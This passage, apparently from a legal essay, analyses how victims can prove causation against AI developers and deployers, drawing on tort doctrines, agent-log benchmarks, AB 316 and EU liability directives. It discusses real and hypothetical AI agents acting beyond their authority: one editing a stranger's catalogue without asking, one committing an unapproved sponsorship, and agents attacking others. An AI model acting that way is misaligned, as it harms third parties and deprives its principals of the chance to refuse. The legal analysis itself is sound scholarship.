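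The claim of misuse treats Adam's own conduct as an intervening act. American courts have traditionally regarded suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital may have towards a patient. A court may have to decide whether a company whose chatbot talks with a teenager for months has a similar duty.

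Doctors and psychologists can give evidence about how such conversations affect vulnerable teenagers, but nobody can find out what Adam would have done after different conversations, even with a complete record. In a related case, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who also died, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that he believes these conversations convinced Mathias he would suffer because of his character. The father's case depends on how the conversations affected his son, and the word count only shows which topics recurred in them.

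The Raines' case was still pending at the start of December 2026, and no jury had decided what caused Adam's death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the suits the court considered coordinating. In February a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years.

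### Finding the faulty step in a log

When an agent harms someone through software alone, the log may record most of what happened. Yao proposes that courts treat the log as the main evidence and ask four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set the overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals and tool calls connect that goal to the step? Did the agent have permission to take the step? Did the agent take the step without asking even though it was risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected a stranger?

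Yao applies these questions to an agent that Sebastian Heyneman asked to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved the expense. Yao would therefore examine whether the software gave Heyneman a real chance to refuse, and might hold its developer or deployer liable if it didn't.

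The purchasing agent's log would look similar. The owners told the agent to keep the shelves full, and when an order was rejected, the agent pursued that goal by editing a stranger's catalogue without asking. The password allowed the edit, though the owners had never requested it. The log can show where a check was missing, but not whether an owner would have refused the edit if asked.

Logs are harder to interpret when several agents work together. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could use such logs to identify the cause of a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible in each log and its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the but-for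 test to a single step. The language models received the logs whole, one step at a time, or in halves. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model work out why an error had happened, replace it with a correct action and predict what would have followed. This method identified the faulty step in 47.5 per cent of the logs from automatically designed systems and 29.3 per cent of those from a system designed by hand. In 2026, Microsoft researchers released *AgentRx*, which checks each step against rules drawn from tool specifications and company policies. On 115 failed runs, it was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than simple prompting at locating the critical step. Stronger models will probably improve on all these results.

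A method that is right 47.5 per cent of the time on average would be weak evidence on its own, but an expert witness could combine it with other records. The tests also involve finding only one decisive error, whereas a court can hold several careless parties liable. In the purchasing-agent case, the earliest mistake was the conversion tool's shifted column, and correcting it would have prevented everything that followed. Whoever built the scaffold could still be liable, because it ran the model's command without asking anybody.

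The necessary log often doesn't exist. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in 2026, describes an agent from one company that passes part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. No person chose that combination, and the firm using the first agent may not know the others took part. Suppose the first agent asks for help with a rejected order, the second turns this into an instruction to correct the catalogue, and the third makes the edit. If only the edit is recorded, the third agent looks responsible even though it followed the second agent's instruction.

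Srinivasan considers it nearly impossible to show which agent in a chain caused the harm without a record of what passed between the agents, and proposes that the law require a record of every handoff. A victim could instead sue the firm that started the task. Gabison and Xian suggest that when an agent picks other agents to do parts of its work, a court would probably ask whether the firm supervised that agent carefully. The victim then wouldn't have to find the faulty agent, but would still have to show that better supervision would have prevented the harm.

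### Replaying the accident

An expert can sometimes test a but-for claim by running the agent again with one component changed. The expert first restores the model, instructions, memory and tool responses to their state just before the accident, then runs the agent from that point many times. The expert then changes one thing, such as the price list or the scaffold's instructions, and repeats the experiment. *AgenTracer* (2025) used such replays to automatically find the decisive errors in failed runs.

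Suppose the purchasing agent corrupts the catalogue in 300 out of 1,000 replays that start when the supplier's system rejects the order. With a correct price list, it never corrupts the catalogue. With an added instruction not to edit suppliers' records, it does so 120 times. Assuming the instruction caused no new accidents, it would have prevented about 60 per cent of these. That is enough to show that leaving it out probably caused this accident.

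The replay gives a percentage instead of a definite answer because a model's outputs are partly random. Gabison and Xian cite research from 2023 showing that a model can behave differently when given the same prompt twice. Rare failures also take many replays to study. If the agent corrupted the catalogue only once in 10,000 replays, an expert would need about 100,000 replays to see ten failures. At $1 each, the replays would cost about $100,000, a quarter of what the supplier lost.

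The model may also no longer be available. Developers regularly replace old models, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the Raines' case was pending. A developer may keep a private copy, but an outside expert can use it only if the developer agrees or a court orders access. The current model is a poor substitute, because the developer may have fixed the fault since the accident.

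If a log records the agent's commands but not the instructions and tool responses that led to them, nobody can recreate the situation from it. The expert could guess at the missing text, but small differences in wording can change what a model does. The tools may also have changed, and a thousand test runs on the supplier's real catalogue could damage it, so the expert would have to build an imitation.

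Replays work best for questions about scaffolds and tools, because an expert can change an instruction or a permission in minutes. Testing whether different training would have prevented an accident requires training another model, or at least adjusting a copy of the old one, which only the developer may be able to do. Replays also can't show whether an owner would have clicked "yes" if asked to approve the action.

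### Evidence in the defendant's hands

The supplier has the records of its damage, but the people it might sue hold almost everything else it needs. The owners have the scaffold's log, and the developer has the test results, the old model and its own record of the requests. A court can order them to hand over evidence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of a former boyfriend who she feared would use ChatGPT to plan violence. But a court can't order anyone to produce a log that never existed, and the operator of the agent that attacked the software maintainer deleted the machine it ran on.

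Defendants sometimes need logs too. Herbosch notes that a company may struggle to show it was careful if it doesn't monitor its agent. Lee and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies to keep records of an agent's permissions, testing and approvals. A careful company therefore has a good reason to keep a log, but a careless one may expect a log to hurt its defense, and will keep one only if the law requires it or courts hold the missing record against the company.

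### Judging conduct without opening the black box

Many writers argue that AI creates a causation gap because a model is a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, but several legal scholars think this worry is exaggerated. Ramakrishnan observes that courts already decide whether an employer was careless in hiring or supervising someone without asking a neuroscientist how that person's brain works. They look at how well the employer trained its staff and how often accidents happened. In cases about dangerous cars, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the number of deaths. They could ask similar questions about an AI developer.

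*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes a similar argument about intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he was joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. Courts also convict companies of crimes, although companies have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes and attribute it to the people and companies behind it, without deciding whether the agent really intends anything.

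Herbosch writes that the black-box concern about causation "should not be overstated". The law usually requires a defendant to have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Courts have also dealt with similar uncertainty in medical cases, where it is often unclear whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

These arguments are persuasive about whether a defendant was careless and who should answer for an agent's actions. A court can find that the developer released the model too early, or that the owners should have supervised it, without knowing why the model generated a particular command. The model's opacity also does not prevent a court from tracing the command through the scaffold to the catalogue, or from working out what the supplier lost. The missing logs that worry Srinivasan are a separate problem that a complete explanation of every model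 would not solve.

The arguments are less persuasive on whether a careless act caused the model's behaviour. Gervais and Nay's point about intention doesn't address whether the harm would have happened anyway. The comparison with human minds is of limited help, because jurors know from experience how people behave. They can judge whether a driver who had slept would have braked in time, but they have no such sense of how another month of safety training would have changed a model. Herbosch accepts that people harmed by AI will face general difficulties in proving causation, and that those harmed outside medical care will struggle to get compensation because courts mostly reserve their more generous rules for medical cases.

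In one respect, though, a model is easier to investigate than a person. An expert with the original model and a full log can roughly recreate the situation and run the agent many times, with and without a particular safeguard. If the developer has kept the model, the supplier may therefore be able to show that a simple safeguard would have stopped the edit. The supplier will have more trouble showing that the developer would have added the safeguard after one more round of tests, because that depends on what the developer's managers would have decided.

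## How courts already ease proof of causation

Long before AI, courts heard cases from people who had clearly suffered harm but couldn't get the evidence to prove who or what had caused it. Judges responded with several exceptions to the ordinary rules of proof. Some let a jury infer the missing fact, some treat it as true unless the defendant disproves it, and some divide the damages among everyone who might be responsible. Each exception addresses a particular kind of missing proof, so one that helps a victim who doesn't know whose product did the damage may be useless to a victim who doesn't know whether more care would have prevented it.

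### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but the court let him recover damages and left the flour dealer to offer another explanation. It reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

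The inference covers causation as well as carelessness. If carelessness causes most accidents of a certain kind, it probably caused this one too. The claimant must still show that the accident is of that kind and that the defendant is the person whose carelessness would usually explain it.

American courts use two versions of the test. The older one requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. This works for a barrel in a warehouse, but Ramakrishnan thinks control is weak evidence of whether an AI developer was careless. The newer version requires only that such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of people in the defendant's position. It is also hard to apply to an agent, because nobody has recorded how often well-trained models rewrite a stranger's catalogue. Herbosch points out that it may be unclear whether harm came from poor development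 or from the imperfections of an otherwise excellent system.

Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule for AI, called a malfunction doctrine. If a claimant showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case would go to a jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer proved otherwise. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. Many states already let juries infer a defect when an ordinary product obviously malfunctions.

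A clerk who tried to correct a supplier's part numbers would probably not have committed a crime, so only the second definition might cover the purchasing agent. The supplier could reasonably expect a customer's ordering software to leave the rest of its catalogue alone.

The doctrine would spare claimants some of the trouble of finding experts. According to Ramakrishnan, many people who understand the most capable models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, while others need the developers' permission to study the models. Claimants might then have less reason to investigate what the developer did wrong. But proof of serious wrongdoing can increase damages, and many of the suits against OpenAI already allege in detail that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

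Ramakrishnan offers the malfunction doctrine as a way to prove carelessness and assumes that the claimant can prove causation separately, but the doctrine would also help a little with causation. Under it, a serious malfunction suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. A jury that accepts this has already accepted that proper testing would have revealed the model's tendency to edit other companies' records. The supplier would still have to show that the developer would have fixed the fault and that the fix would have worked that Friday night.

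### Presuming that care would have helped

A manufacturer that fails to warn of a danger can argue that the victim would have ignored the warning anyway. In *Coffman v. Keene Corp* (1993), an asbestos worker had no evidence that he would have followed a warning, but the trial judge told the jury to presume that he would have. The New Jersey Supreme Court approved this "heeding presumption". The claimant must still show that the product needed a warning and that following it would have prevented the harm. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the claimant ignored similar warnings.

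The trial judge in *Coward v. Owens-Corning*, another asbestos case, considered the presumption a "logical corollary" of a rule that favours manufacturers. A company that gives a warning may assume that people will follow it, so a company that gives none should have to accept the same assumption. Bexis (2014), who surveyed the law for defence lawyers, reports that Alabama instead requires substantial evidence that the victim would have read and followed a warning. New York's highest court declined to settle the matter in a 2016 asbestos case, according to a later New York ruling.

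Suppose the developer knew that its model sometimes edited other companies' records but didn't tell the people who deployed it. The supplier could ask a court to presume that the two owners would have heeded a warning and required approval for such edits. The presumption is less convincing here than in an asbestos case, because workers have a stronger reason to protect their own lungs than the owners would have had to protect a stranger's catalogue.

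A court could extend the idea by presuming that a developer would have acted on a bad test result. This presumption would supply one of the hardest parts of the supplier's case. The developer would find it awkward to rebut, since it would have to tell the jury it would have released a dangerous model anyway.

The Second Circuit gave a more general rule in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Doctors working for the US government prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum dose of the drug Danocrine. She took it for a month and later developed a fatal lung disease. Expert witnesses could link the drug to the disease, but her estate also had to show that the overdose had caused it, since a normal dose might have done the same.

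If an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court or jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. The claimant must still prove the careless act and show that the harm was the kind that made the act careless. Judge Guido Calabresi used this reasoning to uphold an award of just over $1 million. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls the ruling the most provocative case of its type.

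Under this rule, a jury could find that leaving out tests for unauthorised edits had caused an unauthorised edit. A developer that keeps the basic safety regime when the law requires the advanced one owes nothing for a catastrophe under the ordinary standard, because complying would have prevented only half of the catastrophes. A jury applying *Zuchowicz* could make the developer pay for every catastrophe that occurs.

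The word "could" matters a great deal to a developer with few assets. Complying costs $50 million, while the basic regime costs $10 million plus a 1 per cent chance of losing everything the developer has. A developer with $5 billion would comply only if it thought the chance of a jury finding causation was above 80 per cent. A developer with $500 billion could pay for the whole $200 billion catastrophe, so it would comply even if it thought that chance was only 3 per cent.

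### When carelessness is clear, and when it isn't

Weil argues that victims will rarely be able to show that more careful development would have prevented their injuries. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already require less proof of causation once they are sure the defendant was careless, particularly if the claimant has gathered all the evidence reasonably available. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a crew member who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. A search might well have failed, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages.

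In another case Ramakrishnan cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened. California's highest court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could treat missing logs the same way. If a deployer was careless to run an agent without a log, it would have to prove that its carelessness had not caused the harm.

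Juries also tend to decide carelessness and causation together, in a single verdict that gives no reasons, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. This makes the reply to Weil persuasive when, for example, a developer's managers ignored their own staff's warnings that a model was dangerous.

But in *Zuchowicz*, the government admitted it had been careless. In AI cases, the two sides will often disagree about how much testing was reasonable, as OpenAI and the Raine family do. A judge who doubts that the developer did anything wrong has little reason to be lenient about causation.

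The malfunction doctrine would avoid this problem by letting the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. But that inference doesn't identify a particular careless act, and the rule in *Zuchowicz* requires a court to know what the act was so it can tell which kind of accident the act made more likely.

Combining the two rules could also make developers pay for many accidents that care would not have prevented. Suppose two developers' models each perform a billion tasks a year. The careful developer's model malfunctions 500 times, and the careless one's 1,000 times. If a court can't tell which developer's model malfunctioned, the odds are two to one that it was the careless developer's, so a jury could reasonably infer carelessness. But 500 of the careless developer's malfunctions would have happened even with care, so carelessness caused only 500 of the 1,500. A jury that inferred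 carelessness and then presumed causation would side with the victim even though there was only a one-in-three chance that carelessness caused the malfunction.

A careful developer could still avoid liability by proving it took precautions, so the combined rule would give developers a reason to keep good records. Ramakrishnan accepts that the malfunction doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability. When carelessness is in doubt, the reply therefore works only by moving partway towards the strict liability Weil wanted. None of these rules helps a victim who can't show which model an attacker used, even when the developer was clearly careless.

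### When one of several defendants did it

On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men in California. Both fired at a bird that had flown between them and Summers, and one pellet hit him in the eye. The trial court found both men careless but couldn't tell whose gun had fired the pellet. Each was as likely as not to have fired it, so under the ordinary rule neither would have had to pay. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California required each man to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so the court held both liable for the whole injury.

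The claimant must show that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the harm. Courts enforce the first condition. In *Durr v. Jewitt*, the California Court of Appeal declined to apply the rule and described the hunters as "clearly culpable".

Suppose the coffee-parts supplier had given the same password to two customers, both running careless agents, and could tell from its records only that someone using that password had ruined the catalogue. Each customer would have to clear itself or be liable for the full $400,000. A firm with a complete log could easily clear itself, which would give firms a reason to keep one. If the two owners were to blame but could pay only $50,000, the supplier could collect the rest from the other customer, unless that customer could prove its innocence.

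The rule might also weaken the incentive to publish a model's weights, because missing records would no longer protect the developer. If a victim could narrow the possibilities to two carelessly released models, a developer that had published its weights would lack the records that a developer hosting its own model could use to clear itself.

The method becomes unfair when there are many suspects. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed a drug called DES to prevent miscarriages, and it caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Judith Sindell, who had a tumour removed, didn't know which of about 200 companies had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold the five companies before it responsible for the whole injury, since perhaps none of them had made those pills.

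They created market-share liability instead. A claimant who, through no fault of her own, can't identify the maker may sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each pays damages in proportion to its share of sales unless it proves it couldn't have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California decided that a single company with 10 per cent of sales did not have a substantial share.

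Suppose three AI developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. All three were careless about safeguards, and a criminal used one of their models to cause a $1 million loss, but nobody can tell which one. The developers would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. If the smallest had gone bankrupt, the victim would get only $800,000, because the Supreme Court of California held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that the others need not cover a missing company's share.

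One judge in *Sindell* objected that a company might have to pay even though it almost certainly had nothing to do with the injury. The majority answered that each company's total payments across all the cases would roughly match the harm its own pills had done. This works because every company used the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous. But AI models differ in their training and safeguards, and criminals will choose those that refuse least often. The table shows what might happen over 100 such attacks.

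| Developer's market share | Attacks using its model | Harm caused | Payment under market-share liability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 | $10 million | $50 million |
| 30% | 30 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 20% | 60 | $60 million | $20 million |

The safest developer pays five times the harm it caused, while the most dangerous pays a third of the harm it caused. Suppose the most dangerous developer could prevent 50 of its 60 attacks with a $15 million safeguard, and the attackers wouldn't switch to another model. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm but reduce the developer's damages by only a fifth of that, $10 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

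A court could correct for this by weighting each developer's share by how readily its model helps with attacks. It would need a reliable test of the versions available at the time, and a definition of market share that covers companies that give their models away and so have no sales. Market-share liability fits better when many companies host copies of one downloadable model and the victim knows which model was used but not which company hosted it. Those copies are nearly identical, apart from any safeguards the hosts have added.

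Asbestos cases pose a different problem, because many defendants may have contributed to the same disease. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had breathed dust from several companies' products for more than 30 years, although nobody could say which exposure had made him ill. California's highest court went further in 1997, ruling that a cancer victim must prove exposure to the defendant's asbestos and that it contributed substantially to the total dose, and so to the risk of cancer. The victim need not prove that the defendant's fibres started the tumour. Ramakrishnan considers asbestos by far the most important example of courts relaxing proof of causation.

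The asbestos rule might help the family of a teenager who had spent months talking to several companies' chatbots. Each company could be liable if its conversations had substantially increased the teenager's risk of suicide. But while doctors knew that asbestos causes cancer and that more exposure means more risk, there is no comparable evidence about how much a given set of conversations adds to the risk of suicide. The rule would not help the supplier, because a single command corrupted its catalogue.

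### Paying for a 40 per cent chance

Courts could also use proportional liability, which scales damages to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer's carelessness caused a $1 million loss, the victim gets nothing under the ordinary standard but $400,000 under proportional liability. At 60 per cent, the victim would get $600,000 instead of the full $1 million. American courts already do something similar when a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a chance of recovery. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI.

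The supplier in the purchasing-agent case had about a 41 per cent chance of being right about all four steps in its claim against the developer. If damages were proportional to that chance, it would receive $164,000 of the full $400,000. If replays showed that an extra instruction would have prevented 60 per cent of such accidents, whoever carelessly left it out would owe $240,000 instead of $400,000.

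Suppose 100 people each lose $1 million, and a developer's carelessness caused 40 of the losses, but nobody can tell which. Under the ordinary standard the developer pays nothing, so it has no reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that would have prevented all 40. Under proportional liability it pays $40 million, which equals the harm its carelessness caused. If its carelessness had caused 60 of the losses, the ordinary standard would make it pay for all 100. That could lead it to take excessive precautions if it wasn't sure what a court would consider reasonable.

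Proportional liability compensates individual victims less accurately than the ordinary standard does. When the developer pays each of the 100 people $400,000, the 40 with good claims receive $24 million too little and the other 60 receive $24 million that nobody owed them, for a total error of $48 million. Under the ordinary standard, the only error is the $40 million that the 40 victims don't receive. Someone who cares mainly about deterrence should still prefer proportional liability, but someone who wants each victim to get the right amount has reason to keep the ordinary standard.

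Small mistakes in estimating the probability of causation matter less under proportional liability. For a $1 million loss, raising the estimate from 49 to 51 per cent adds $20,000 to the award, whereas under the ordinary standard it adds the full $1 million. But weak claims become worth bringing. If there were a 5 per cent probability that the defendant caused the same loss, the victim could claim $50,000, which might exceed the cost of a trial. Courts could refuse claims below some minimum probability, but developers would then have no reason to take precautions that prevent only a small share of accidents.

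Proportional liability would lead the developer with $5 billion to choose the advanced regime. If the developer kept the basic regime and a catastrophe followed, it would owe half of $200 billion, which is far more than it has. It would therefore lose everything after every catastrophe, just as it would if it were liable for the whole amount.

### California's AB 316

California's legislature has rejected a narrower argument, that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does on its own. The governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) that October, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the resulting *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

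Few defendants have tried this defence. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own promise of a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about $812. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the case and found no example of such a defence succeeding. The statute therefore bars a defence that was already weak.

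Industry groups worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate then added the clause that preserves other defences. In the purchasing-agent case, the developer couldn't argue that the model decided by itself to edit the catalogue. It could still argue that:

- more testing would not have prevented the edit;
- nobody could have foreseen that the model would do such a thing;
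- an owner's decision to let the agent run unwatched was the real cause;
- the conversion tool's maker, the scaffold's volunteers or the supplier should bear part of the loss.

A developer accused of enabling a cyberattack could likewise argue that the attacker used somebody else's model.

The statute rules out the defence that the model acted on its own, but defendants may bring back part of it by arguing that they could not have predicted what the model would do. Courts can limit this argument by asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer that sells a model for use in agents would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent changing the wrong records.

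The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates AB 316 with the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A self-driving car using the software speeds up at a road closure and hits a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the company's negligence caused the accident because the accident would not have happened without the defective software. But the negligence was the failure to test, and under AB 316 the pedestrian must still prove that testing would have led the company to fix the fault. One of the bill's supporters acknowledged that it doesn't make victims' cases easier to prove.

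The statute also doesn't divide liability among several companies whose agents cause harm together. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could add a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent, which hands out tasks to the others, is primarily responsible. The victim could then start with that developer, which would have to produce evidence that another company was to blame.

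## The European Union's presumptions of causality

Srinivasan wants legislators to add a rebuttable presumption, and the European Union has already tried this. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published two draft directives. A directive sets results that each member country must achieve by passing its own law. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims of AI systems prove causation in negligence claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

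### Who loses when the evidence is missing

A rebuttable presumption of causation matters most when nobody can tell what happened. The claimant normally loses such a case, but if the court presumes causation, the defendant loses instead. The presumption makes little difference when the evidence is good, because whichever side is right can prove it.

Suppose a careless company's agents are involved in 100 accidents, each costing a stranger $100,000. The evidence shows that carelessness caused 30 of them and had nothing to do with another 30. Nobody can tell whether it caused the other 40, though in fact it caused half of them. The company ought to pay for 50 accidents, or $5 million. Under the ordinary rule it pays $3 million, and with a presumption of causation it pays $7 million.

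If the company kept a log that settled the 40 unclear cases, it would pay $5 million under either rule. The log would add $2 million to its damages under the ordinary rule but save it $2 million under the presumption. A presumption can thus give companies a reason to create evidence that would otherwise leave them worse off.

Legislators could go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant would have to disprove causation even if the claimant had shown nothing to suggest it. Businesses objected to this when the Commission consulted them, and the Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool".

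### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) dealt with claims based on fault, the European counterpart of negligence. It would have protected companies as well as people and covered any damage that national law compensates.

Article 3 let a court order a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a specific high-risk AI system that might have caused damage. (The EU's AI Act classes systems for screening job applicants, for example, as high-risk.) Victims could apply before suing, which would have helped them work out whom to sue, but only if the company had already refused their request and they had enough evidence to make a claim plausible. Once they had sued, they could also seek evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, if they had made every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant. The court had to limit disclosure to what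 was necessary and proportionate, and it had to protect trade secrets.

A claimant could also have asked the court to order that evidence be kept. If a defendant disobeyed an order to keep or disclose evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. This presumption would have applied to a company that deleted a log despite an order to keep it, but not to one that had never kept a log.

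Article 4 contained the presumption of causality. It divided causation into two links, from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output (or its failure to produce one), and from that output to the damage. The court would presume only the link from fault to output, and only under three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed an order under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a legal duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred. Failing to file documents with a regulator would not count in a claim for a broken leg.
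2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output. The Commission's example is a deployer that fails to keep a system within its permitted area of operation, where the damage then happens outside that area.
3. The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

The rules also depended on the kind of system and who was using it.

| Defendant | Faults that counted | Further limit on the presumption |
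|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk system | Breaches of AI Act duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or correcting faults | None if the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Chiefly ignoring the instructions for using, monitoring or suspending it, or feeding it irrelevant data | The same |
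| Developer or deployer of any other system | Breaches of any legal duty directly intended to prevent the damage | Applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Person using AI privately | Depended on the kind of system, as above | Applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system ran, or had failed to control its operating conditions when they were required and able to |

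For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably access the evidence and expertise needed to prove causation. This rewarded companies for keeping good records and sharing them. The rule for private users protected people who used a product as its maker intended, such as someone who left a household agent's temperature limit in place. Someone who removed the limit could have faced the presumption.

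A defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. In the purchasing-agent case, the developer might have replayed the accident with the missing safeguard added. If the model had made the same edit every time, leaving out the safeguard would have made no difference.

If that accident had happened in the EU with this directive in force, the court would have presumed the whole link from fault to output. That link includes everything the supplier had to show about what more testing would have achieved, so it would no longer have mattered that the supplier had only a 41 per cent chance of being right about every step.

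Reaching that point would have been difficult. An ordering agent is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 3 would not have given the supplier the developer's test results, which it needed to prove that the testing was careless. The court would also have had to find the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The supplier would still have had to trace the command through the scaffold to the catalogue, and national law would have determined whether a ruined catalogue counted as damage.

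The presumption fits the two owners less well. They were careless in leaving the agent unsupervised, but they could have argued that this failed to stop the output and did not influence it. The European Commission also meant to exclude cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person decided to act on it. That might have excluded a claim like the Raines', in which the damage came about through a person's response to a chatbot.

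### Why the Commission withdrew it

Lawmakers set the proposal aside until they had adopted the AI Act in 2024. That September, a study for the European Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability. The Commission instead announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In May 2025, the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while the legal affairs committee still planned to vote on it in January 2026. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

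A year later, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability, Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the Parliament, opposes reviving the directive because she thinks the AI Act is enough and European developers already lag their American and Chinese rivals.

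Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The debate revived in autumn 2026 after incidents in which agents reached external organisations during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses some of these incidents with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Even Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

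Benifei's point about fines is a better argument about compensation than about deterrence, because fines paid to the state can still deter a company. Síkela's point about the Product Liability Directive is only a partial answer, because that directive protects individuals and not companies, so Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI. The withdrawn directive would not have helped Hugging Face much either, because there is little doubt about whose agents attacked it. It would have been more useful to businesses like the supplier, which know what an agent did but can't prove that more careful development would have prevented it.

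### Who can claim under the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Because liability is strict, it mostly doesn't matter what more testing would have achieved.

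The directive applies to products that first reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the new directive nor the old one until a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could matter for AI models, which developers often update.

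Only individuals have a right to compensation, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim, and an organisation can sue on behalf of a group if the law allows it. They can claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used the data for work.

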